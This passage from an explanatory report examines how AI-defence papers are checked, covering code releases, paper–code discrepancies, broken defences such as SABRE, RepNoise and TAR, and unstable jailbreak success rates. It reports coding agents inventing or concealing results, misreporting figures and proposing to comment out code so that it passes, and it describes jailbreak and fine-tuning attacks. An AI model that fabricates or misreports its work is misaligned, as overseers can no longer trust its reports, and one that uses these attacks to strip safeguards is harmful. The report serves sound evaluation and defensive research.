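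Russinovich releases the training code, the evaluation programs, the settings for each model and the numerical verdicts. He withholds the false answers used in training, the dangerous text the models produced, and the modified models themselves. He states that the public code alone cannot reproduce the exact training runs or the judgments of individual answers. The paper still contains a reminder that the anonymous location of the artifacts "must be finalized before submission".

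Neither the gap nor the reminder makes the release a placeholder, because no function stands in for the missing material and there is an obvious safety reason for withholding it. But the paper doesn't give an address for the code, and outsiders will be able to use the numerical verdicts only to check the arithmetic, not whether an answer really was wrong. For that they have to rely on the paper's own audits. In the cases that a blinded expert could decide, the expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal errors reported by the AI judge. The expert also found many errors that the judge had missed, particularly in models without the defence. Adjusting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it stayed positive for the models covered by the audit.

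Some of the evidence in *Fool's Gold* should be easier for others to reproduce. In one experiment, Russinovich trained a model to produce a harmless marker word instead of false instructions. After training under a simulated attack, the marker's average probability was 0.55% in the released model and 99.98% after a real attack. After ordinary training, it was 78.31% in the released model and 0.14% after a real attack. A second team could probably repeat this with much less restricted material, but it would test only whether an attack can switch on a trained behaviour, not whether the false answers mislead anyone.

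### Coding agents as a source of placeholders

Authors increasingly use coding agents to write research code, and several studies have found agents inventing results when an experiment would not run. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and used ten of them to test how well the agent Claude Code carried out experiments. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, the agent often met an error or a missing software package, failed to get the experiment running, and generated simulated results instead. It did this even when the instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate anything.

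The eight-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and an AI judge made the initial finding. However, in a further analysis of papers from two research systems, human annotators checked the evidence that AI judges had collected and confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten tasks for each system. Invented methods were equally common. For example, a paper might claim to use reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) when its code did not.

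*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) later looked more closely at what triggers this behaviour, using 33 tasks that an agent could not honestly complete, for instance because a data file contained column headings but no data. The right response was to stop and explain. Across seven models and 231 runs, human annotators found explicit misconduct in 15.6% of runs, and misconduct or other serious flaws in 34.2%. In one run, Claude reported 2,400 rows of sensor data from an empty file and then recommended a maintenance schedule. In another, Qwen had no access key for the model it was supposed to call. It wrote a fake reply with a plausible message number and usage statistics, a more detailed version of the simulated model reply in the examples above, and delivered an analysis as if the call had succeeded.

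The team then repeated the missing-data tasks with and without instructions that forbade the agent to stop or report failure.

| | With pressure to finish | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs that concealed the fabrication | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about inventing data, but they invented it about as often. The 63 runs are 21 combinations of model and task, each repeated three times with very similar results, so the sample is effectively smaller than 63. The rate was about 57%, although the abstract gives the impression that every model generated synthetic data throughout the missing-data tasks. Because the tasks were designed to be impossible to complete honestly, these percentages do not estimate how often agents invent results in ordinary work.

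Agents also differ widely in how often the results they report conflict with their own code and logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each and found such conflicts in 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code. An automated reviewer that saw only the text still gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, the scores of all three agents fell.

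A number that conflicts with a paper's own files may have been misreported rather than made up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions had passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The benchmark's judge almost never flagged hard-coded values. This is good evidence that unsupported figures are not always invented, though the judge could have missed some hard-coding, and a second judge passed about twice as many submissions in a sample of 30.

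These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, since the studies used different agents and tasks. An agent that can't run an experiment may invent its output, while an agent that has run dozens may copy a number from the wrong experiment. In a defence paper, the second error could mean reporting a small model's attack success rate as a large model's.

These studies show that complete files, confident comments and a polished paper have become weak evidence that an experiment took place. They don't show how many repositories of AI defences contain placeholders, because none of them sampled such repositories. Human authors can also leave placeholders in their code, and an author who used an agent may not know that the agent left them. An agent's own report can be weak evidence too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, cites a test in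 which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified.

### Checks for a reader with an hour

A reader with some programming experience can find many placeholders in about an hour. Each step takes about ten minutes if the software installs easily. Unfamiliar code is best run in an isolated environment with no passwords or private files.

1. List the components that the paper describes and find the function that performs each one. For a "trained classifier", there should be a file with the trained model, or a link to one, and a line that loads it. Read the disclaimers too, but compare them with the main claims. Yang and colleagues found that agents often admitted a limitation in one section and left the conclusions that it undermined unchanged.

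2. Search the repository for words such as "TODO", "mock", "dummy", "simulate" and "random", and for functions that contain only `pass` or return a constant. Many of the results will be innocent, because programmers use simulated components in ordinary software tests. The question is whether the program calls the placeholder when it produces the published figures.

3. Run the defence on a greeting, a long harmless document and one of the paper's own attacks. Identical scores suggest a constant, and scores that change a lot when the same input is repeated may be random. Then remove the access key for the language model and disconnect the network. If the program is supposed to call an online model and still gets a fresh reply, the reply is simulated or comes from a stored file.

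4. Reword ten of the attacks without looking at the filter's rules, and write ten harmless messages that contain typical attack words. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a filter that catches all ten originals and one of the reworded versions needs a closer look. If possible, check first that the reworded attacks still work on the undefended system.

5. Choose the most important figure in the paper and trace it to a results file, then to the run that produced the file. Finding the same number somewhere in the repository is not enough. In the data from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, that test would have accepted 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. The model, the attack set and the settings have to match as well. Where a log gives times, check that they are plausible, since 10,000 calls to an online model are unlikely to have finished in three seconds.

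6. Look for the steps behind the other claims about testing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report on historical texts that claimed a cross-check against catalogues of 30 and 14 items. The code contained no catalogues, only 10 and 11 scores that the agent had assigned itself. An AI judge had given the report full marks.

An AI assistant can speed up these checks, especially finding functions and following a number through the files, but it can also miss things. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI auditors looked for errors in research reports. One report gave the rate at which a system confused two rare classes as 34% instead of 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct value was in the output of a notebook (a file that mixes code with its results) and not in the main results table. It therefore helps to ask the assistant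 for the exact file and line behind each answer, and to open the file and check.

Most of this requires access to the files. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source AI-scientist systems and found failures that are easy to overlook, including leaks of test data and the selection of favourable results after the event. They recommend that journals and conferences require submissions of AI-generated research to include records of the research process. For a defence, those records would include logs of failed runs as well as the final code.

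If a reader can't trace a figure, the next step is to ask the authors for the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that certified only claims it could link to a source with high confidence, but human annotators traced 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another.

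## How often published code supports the paper

Tracing a figure through a repository is useful only if the repository contains the defence that the authors measured. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues treat this as a norm for research on adversarial examples. They note that an eight-page conference paper can rarely fit every detail of a defence, so the source code "can be seen as the definitive reference for the algorithm". They also ask authors to release the trained model behind the paper's figures, since tests of a different model may not be comparable with the published ones.

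The guide also recommends installation instructions that cover all the other software a defence needs, and a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a single input. Authors tend to write code that processes thousands of test inputs efficiently, but someone new to the defence first needs to see what it does to one. Without usable code, testers have to re-implement the defence themselves. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer re-implementing a group of defences from the 2018 ICLR, a machine-learning conference, than evaluating their security.

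### Four questions about a release

Surveys of how well researchers follow this norm are hard to compare, because "reproducible" can refer to the answer to any of four questions.

1. Is there code?
2. Is the code complete?
3. Does it run?
4. Does it give the reported result?

Papers differ in how much of their code they release. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, distinguish papers with no code, papers with a trained model and the code for using it, and papers that also come with the training code. If a team builds an email filter and releases only the trained detector, a second team can attack it but can't check whether the test emails were also in the training data. Even a release with training code may cover only some of the paper's experiments.

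Code can also run without testing a paper's claims. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that installs and runs the code of security papers. During development, the agent once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would have made the computer ignore every line. The program would have finished without an error but calculated nothing. The team changed the agent's instructions to prevent this.

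### Machine-learning papers at security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on machine learning from four leading security conferences, held between 2013 and 2022. Heye and colleagues summarise the results as follows:

- 298 of the 744 papers (40%) came with artifacts.
- About 57% of the artifacts included a README file with instructions for installing and running the code.
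- Olszewski and colleagues managed to run 46% of the artifacts, or about 137.
- 20% of the repositories they tested gave the results reported in the paper.

The last percentage depends on which repositories count as tested. If all 298 count, an outside team could obtain the reported results from the code of about 60 papers, or 8% of the original 744. If only the repositories that ran count, the number falls to about 27, or less than 4%. Both figures are low mainly because 446 papers had no artifacts to test.

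The share of code that runs also depends on how much repair work the testers allow. Heye and colleagues evaluated their agent on the same dataset, which by their count contains 311 papers with code. For only 26% of these papers did the code run "out of the box", meaning that the README's instructions were enough. The higher figure of 46% probably includes code that Olszewski and colleagues had to fix first.

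Code that doesn't run is weak evidence against the paper's method. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Raff, who tried to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if he reproduced at least 75% of its claims. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%. The best predictor of success was a readable paper with clear implementation details. Many methods with missing or broken code may therefore work, but checking them takes far more effort than running a script.

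### Code sharing since 2022

Many leading security conferences now offer artifact evaluation, but it remains voluntary, according to Heye and colleagues. They cite M. Liu, X. Huang and colleagues, who examined 1,487 artifacts from software-engineering papers submitted between 2017 and 2022 and found no significant improvement in quality over that period.

Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. The share with public code rose for several years, then fell at all five conferences in 2025. At two of them, ICLR and CVPR, the decline began in 2023. The 2025 figures may improve because some authors publish their code months after the paper, but this delay is a less convincing explanation for a decline that began in 2023. A shift towards theory can't explain the decline, because the share of papers on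 topics that call for experiments was growing. The share of papers with trained models also fell, though less sharply.

From their own experience, Hicsonmez and colleagues list three common reasons for withholding code: the authors had no time to tidy it up, the person who wrote it has left, or their company doesn't want to disclose it. They reject lack of time as an excuse, because if the code is a mess, the results may be too. They are also sceptical of companies that withhold code to slow down competitors. If the paper is detailed enough for others to rebuild the method, the company gains only a little time, and if it isn't, the paper has little scientific value. This argument is weaker for defences whose withheld material could help an attacker, such as the dangerous text in *Fool's Gold*.

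Authors do have an incentive to share their code. Papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Sharing may not be the cause, since stronger teams may both share more code and write papers that attract more attention.

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will require code any time soon, so they propose two smaller checks during peer review. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, and also the model's raw outputs with a short program that calculates the published scores from them. For a defence, the outputs could be the system's responses to every attack, and the program could count the successes. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour.

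These checks would catch a wrong total or a number copied from the wrong run, both common errors in agent-written papers. They would not show that the defence produced the outputs, and Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the files. They would still be a clear improvement on reporting only a percentage, especially when a defence's code can't be released.

AI agents may eventually make it easier to test whether code runs. Of the 82 repositories that had run out of the box, the agent built by Heye and colleagues got 23 working. It also reported success with 46 repositories that had not run out of the box. It may have repaired some of these, but the results are worth checking because the agent had proposed commenting out one program. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

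### Defences that other teams tried to run

The surveys above cover machine learning in general. Two teams have recorded what happened when they needed working code for published defences.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples. They needed as many different defences as possible, so they started with almost every paper uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years.

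| Selection step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence, according to the language model GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with public code, and different enough from the others | 211 |
| The team could get the code working | 46 |

The drop from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how many defences lack code, because the team also removed papers that weren't about defences or that proposed near-duplicates of other defences. For example, dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, and many of these variants make no difference to an attacker.

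The drop from 211 to 46 is more informative, because it shows that the team could use only 22% of the defences with public code after a few hours of work on each. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for training a new model or installing other software, although the team gives no count for each cause. The team stresses that it is not accusing these papers of errors, since in many cases it just couldn't set up a suitable environment. The 46 papers gave the benchmark 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences also have a third-party version.

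Code that is hard to run can protect a defence from criticism without making it more secure. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had rewritten as simple exercises for a Google self-study course. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of these but only 11 of the 51 research implementations. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A human attacker with limited time may give up for similar reasons, leaving the published success rate unchallenged.

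*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers combine several defences in one system. The team selected 35 published techniques, some for protection against attacks and others for privacy, fairness or proof of ownership. Eleven had no public artifacts. The team dropped four more because they worked on tables of data rather than images. Of the remaining 20, six had bugs that the team could not fix.

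That left 14 techniques, some of which needed small repairs such as replacing outdated function calls. The team counted a result as reproduced if it was within 3% of the published figure. It also accepted some techniques that missed the original figure but gave consistent results with other data or modified code.

The combined system included eleven techniques. Code can reproduce a paper's figure and still be unsuitable for such a system, for instance if it prints a final score but produces no model or dataset for the next component to use. One technique labelled each data point as normal or suspicious but didn't remove the suspicious ones, so the team had to add that step. Anyone who wants to deploy a defence is likely to face the same problem.

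Sharma and colleagues compare their success rate of about 40% with the 20% reported by Olszewski and colleagues, but the two rates are calculated differently. The 40% is 14 out of all 35 papers, while the 20%, according to Heye and colleagues, covers only tested repositories. Sharma and colleagues succeeded with 14 of the 20 repositories they tried, so their comparable rate is 70%. The difference is most likely due to how the papers were selected. Olszewski and colleagues examined hundreds of papers from four conferences, while Sharma and colleagues chose a small number of leading techniques that they hoped to use.

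These samples come mostly or entirely from conferences and journals, except the arXiv sample, which mixes preprints with published work, so they don't measure how often unreviewed releases fail. Unreviewed defences could do worse, because no reviewer has asked their authors for a missing file. They could also do better, because a new release has had less time to go out of date, and one that consists of a repository contains at least some code. Coding agents make it easy to produce an installation guide and a program that runs without errors, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than it was for the papers of 2013–2022.

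### When the paper and the code describe different methods

Code can run and give the published figure while using a different method from the one in the paper. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) call this a paper–code discrepancy if the conflict is meaningful, so that the code doesn't faithfully reproduce the reported method. They distinguish three types, shown here with invented examples of an email filter.

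| Type | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: the code follows another logic | In the paper, the detector reads the whole email. In the code, it reads the first 500 words. | An attack near the end of a long email gets through. |
| Paper omission: the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The code also rejects every email with a link. | The detector gets the credit for attacks that the link rule stopped. |
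| Code omission: the paper describes a step that the code lacks | The paper describes a second check before the assistant sends anything. The code has no such check. | Nobody can use the code to test the full defence. |

In one of the real cases they collected, the paper describes a model that multiplies its internal values by one set of numbers and then adds another. The code first converts both sets to numbers between 0 and 1, so the multiplication can only shrink values and the addition can only increase them. A team that re-implemented the method from the paper would build a noticeably different model.

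Baumgärtner and Gurevych's definition of a discrepancy excludes ordinary bugs, routine engineering details, and default settings that users can change to match the paper, so the call to a non-existent function in BioDefense's `IntegrityVerifier` is only a bug. Placeholders often do count as discrepancies. A keyword list in place of a trained classifier is a difference, and an empty function in place of a described component is a code omission. Discrepancies can have innocent causes. Different people may write the paper and the code, or the authors may simplify a description for readability or update the code after finishing the paper.

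Comparing the paper with the code can't reveal a step that is missing from both. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that some authors improve their scores by combining several models, or by running a model on several altered copies of each input. These authors barely mention the technique in the paper or leave it out of the public code. Researchers could do the same with an extra filter used only in the final test of a defence. Running the code might expose the omission, because the results would be worse than the published ones.

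### How many discrepancies language models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych confirmed 42 real discrepancies in 10,636 issues (public comments and bug reports) from 1,890 GitHub repositories, or about one for every 45 repositories. They also confirmed 50 in 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper, or about one for every three or four reports. A small language model did the first sorting of the GitHub issues and may have missed some, but the difference between the two rates is large enough to suggest that many discrepancies go unnoticed until somebody tries to reproduce the work.

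The pair then gave 22 language models the papers and code and asked each to list the discrepancies. Another model compared these lists with the known cases. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models did worse when the paper and code were long.

The models found code omissions most easily and paper omissions least easily. To find a code omission, a model can check the code for each step the paper describes. Paper omissions are harder to find because any repository contains many details that nobody would expect to see in the paper, and the model has to work out which ones matter. In the invented example, a model is therefore most likely to miss the undisclosed rule about links, although that rule could account for most of the filter's success.

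When a model reports a discrepancy, it is usually right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 papers and checked the models' reports that didn't match a known discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 94.1% of these reports and GPT-5 in 85.7%. The newly confirmed cases brought the total for the 20 papers to 129 discrepancies, more than six each. This isn't a typical rate, because every paper in the dataset had at least one discrepancy that someone had already reported or the researchers had planted. GPT-5 found 51% of the 129 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41%, so when a model finds no discrepancies, that is poor evidence that the paper and code agree.

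Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, attribute many of the missed cases to searching in only one direction. A model that only looks for the paper's claims in the code can miss code that the paper never mentions. Their system, also called Dude, uses several agents to search in both directions. Some extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others pick out important steps in the code and look for them in the paper.

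The team first tried a simple version of this idea with GPT-5.4 on the same set of real discrepancies. A single agent found 58.7% of them, and 91.5% of the reports that the team scored were correct. Several agents searching in both directions found 75.0%, but only 74.2% of their scored reports were correct. If the test covered all 92 cases, the several agents found 15 more discrepancies than the single agent (69 instead of 54) but raised 19 more false alarms (24 instead of 5).

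Liu and colleagues identified two causes of the false alarms. An agent may interpret a general statement in the paper too narrowly and flag code that is consistent with it. Dude therefore has one agent look in the paper for a more precise description before another checks the code again. Agents may also report trivial details of the code, so Dude filters out steps that don't matter to the paper's contribution. For example, storing a model's numbers less precisely matters in a paper about making models smaller, but not in one about a new way of classifying text. With these additions, Dude's recall was up to 22.8% higher, and its precision up to 9.0% higher, than those of the methods the team compared it with.

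Dude may do worse on a newly released defence than on the test cases, many of which come from public GitHub issues that newer models may have seen during training. A new repository will usually have no such issues. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, which fits this explanation. A reader can partly make up for this weakness by asking an AI assistant to list everything the code does to an input before the defence reaches its decision, and comparing the list with the paper. In the invented example, the link rule should be on that list even if the assistant doesn't recognise it as a discrepancy.

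## Errors in evaluation code and unstable scores

A repository for a defence usually contains the defence and a separate program that attacks it and counts how many attacks succeed. Even if the defence matches the paper exactly, an error in the test can make the published figure wrong. Errors that weaken the attack are especially easy to miss, because the authors see only a good result.

### An impossible accuracy

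*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed defending against adversarial examples by filtering and reconstructing each image before a classifier labels it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper. Researchers judge such defences by their robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter them.

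Nicholas Carlini, who had already broken more than 30 published defences, noticed that some of SABRE's results could not be right. One figure showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No defence can achieve this, as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier can then only guess among ten digits, and is right about 10% of the time.

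Another result showed 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from the images, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that an attacker would then do better by leaving the images alone, so the attacks in the test must have been weaker than no attack.

Carlini attributes these results to gradient masking. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would make a mistake more likely. The attack changes the image slightly in the most promising direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. Gradient masking makes these directions useless, even though small changes to the image could still fool the classifier. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values to one decimal place, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel then appears to have no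 effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't tell which way to change it. An attacker may still succeed by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

### Three versions of SABRE

The gradient masking in SABRE's test came from a bug. The test used a tool that runs part of a defence normally but replaces its gradient with an approximation. Attackers use this tool for steps such as rounding, whose own gradient is useless. The SABRE test applied it to the main filtering step, where it replaced a usable gradient with a misleading one. Carlini removed the tool from that step by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The change affected only the attacker's calculation, not how the defence processed images.

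When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras said that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version, which contained a component that the paper didn't describe. The new test code had the opposite error: it left out the tool at a rounding step that needed it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he reports that this reduced robust accuracy to below baseline levels.

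Diallo and Patras then said that the defence needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks but received neither the code nor a description of the change. He also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success, and published his findings on 6 May 2024. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent him new code with far more extensive changes, which the paper didn't describe either. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

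According to Carlini, the authors argued that the paper could leave out the new component because it wasn't fundamental to the method and conference papers have little space. He replied that if the defence is insecure without the component, the paper should have described it. This seems right, because a page limit justifies leaving out minor settings but not a part that the defence needs to withstand a known attack. Carlini is the only source for most of this correspondence, but he published the first two code changes in full, so anyone with the repository can test them without relying on his account.

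The paper's formal status appears unchanged. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists it in the 2024 proceedings, with no note that it has been retracted or that the defence has been broken.

SABRE had passed peer review, and its public code ran. A second team rerunning the original test would probably have repeated the bug and reproduced the published figure. But the paper contained impossible results, so a reader could have spotted the problem without the code. Carlini found similar claims in a defence paper from the previous year's conference, which reported that only about 30% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5. Since the scale ends at 1, such an attacker can replace any image with any other.

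Authors can check their own test by including an attack that has to succeed. For an image classifier, they can raise the permitted change to 0.5 and see whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. For a prompt-injection filter, they can switch the filter off. If the attacks still fail, the test may be broken.

### Safeguards that fail on the second run

A test without a bug can also mislead if it runs each attack only once. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated two defences for open-weight models. Both were supposed to withstand fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. The team, which included Carlini, used the defence developers' released models and started from the developers' code. They also kept to the developers' threat models, which covered fine-tuning but no other ways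 of editing a model.

The first defence, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test used the examples in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced that result, then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five random seeds (starting values for a program's random choices). At two of the three training speeds tested, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

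The second defence, TAR, removes knowledge that could help someone build weapons and then tries to prevent an attacker from restoring it. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claim in their abstract that the safeguards survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues cite a stronger claim of up to 5,000 steps. The test uses multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as guessing.

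Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR, using five random seeds for each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks left the model scoring no better than guessing and that the third raised its score to about 45%. Those figures were all within the range of the new results, but the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before the developers applied TAR.

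The original figures were therefore real, but they came from runs that happened to go well for the defence. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it. An attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying, and has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, so the worst run matters more than the average when judging whether a safeguard resists attack.

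Averaging over different attacks can hide failures in the same way. The developers tested TAR against 28 "adversaries", but 20 of them used the same fine-tuning method on the same data with different settings. In an invented example, 24 attacks leave the score at 25% and four raise it to 65%. The average is about 31%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker can use one of the four. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power largely broke TAR, but they did not emphasise this in their claims.

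Other small changes to the test affected the results. Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training program with a widely used standard one. They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few training steps made such large changes that they probably damaged the whole model. Making smaller changes at the start avoided this, and the model recovered most of its score. This resembles gradient masking, because the attack had failed for a technical reason while the knowledge was still in the model.

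Two further experiments support this explanation. The team fine-tuned the TAR model only on material that the developers had never tried to remove, and its score on hazardous biology still largely recovered. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. Neither set of examples should have taught the models what they had supposedly forgotten.

Getting hazardous knowledge out of the first released version of TAR didn't even require fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% when its answer was taken from the first position of its output, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o find the answer in the full response. The second version didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. A test of hazardous knowledge alone would have shown only the improvement.

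The exchange between the teams seems to have been more cooperative than in the SABRE case. Tamirisa and colleagues thank Qi, Wei and Carlini for useful discussions, and Qi's team used the second version of TAR for most of its tests at the developers' request. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that both defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to broad claims of durability based on a narrow set of tests.

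Later work has mostly widened the criticism. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that these defences are vulnerable to simple attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning tests are too narrow. People who run a model on their own computers can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

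### When a jailbreak has to work ten times

Jailbreak test scores can also vary because the model under attack can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the judge, usually another language model, can give different verdicts on the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how random each model's output is. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same output for the same input.

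In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) examined how much this randomness affects published attack success rates. They ran four jailbreak methods against five open models and used two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. Most studies count a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues instead required a harmful verdict in each of up to ten evaluations.

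Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For example, the success rate of PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues report a largest drop of 30 points in their abstract, but the largest in their detailed results for this comparison is 24.

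These drops disappeared completely when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0. They conclude that the drops came entirely from the judge's inconsistency, rather than from models refusing a jailbreak the second time. At temperature 1 the effect was much larger. The success rate of the Crescendo method over ten evaluations was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. Their introduction describes this 54-point difference as an inflation of the success rate, but their results show a reduction, which is also what their rule would be expected to produce. If a judge labels a borderline answer harmful 90% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is only 35%.

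The way a test counts repeated tries can affect the score more than the defence does. The table shows the chance that a jailbreak is scored as successful under three counting rules, assuming the tries are independent.

| Chance of success per try | One try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

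Monteuuis and colleagues use the strictest rule to find reliable jailbreaks, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but would usually be a bad way to measure a defence. An attacker who wants an email assistant to forward a confidential file needs to succeed only once, yet a defence that lets the attack through half the time would appear almost perfect in the last column.

For most attacks, changing the random seed caused less variation, at most 20 percentage points. The largest difference for any attack was 50 points, but Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten prompts in this part of the study, so one changed result moved the rate by ten points.

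### One refusal is weak evidence

Nguyen and colleagues tested how repeating harmful requests changes the results when one success is enough. They sent Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and none succeeded in their main test. They then sent each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful at least once, while a language model that also assessed the content counted 25.

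Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request, which explains part of the difference between the judges. The stricter figure may also be too high, because more answers give a judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful and checks 100 independent harmless answers to each request, it will wrongly count about 63% of requests as broken. Still, if even some of the 25 successes were real, a test that sent each request once would have missed them.

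Choosing a stricter judge does not solve the problem, because which judge is stricter depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences. It found no successes for DeepInception, which presents requests as layers of a science-fiction story, while the language-model judge found a success rate of 37.3%. For the requests translated into languages such as Zulu, the classifier found a success rate of 62.7%, compared with the language-model judge's 2.7%. A defence that changed the style of a model's answers could therefore appear to reduce the success rate with one judge and have no effect with another. To find out which judge is right, someone has to label a sample of the answers by hand.

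The number of tries can change which attack looks most dangerous. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests was 32 percentage points ahead of DeepInception when it had five separate searches and DeepInception had one answer. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack to one search and allowed DeepInception five answers, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks stayed the same in their experiments, but they varied the randomness and the number of evaluations, not the tries allowed to each attack. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant, though a swing of 82 points on 50 requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

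### The settings of the attack

An attack can also have many settings, and testing only one can greatly underestimate what an attacker could do. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 combinations of settings on the same 100 requests.

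| Model | Average of the 36 settings | Best setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

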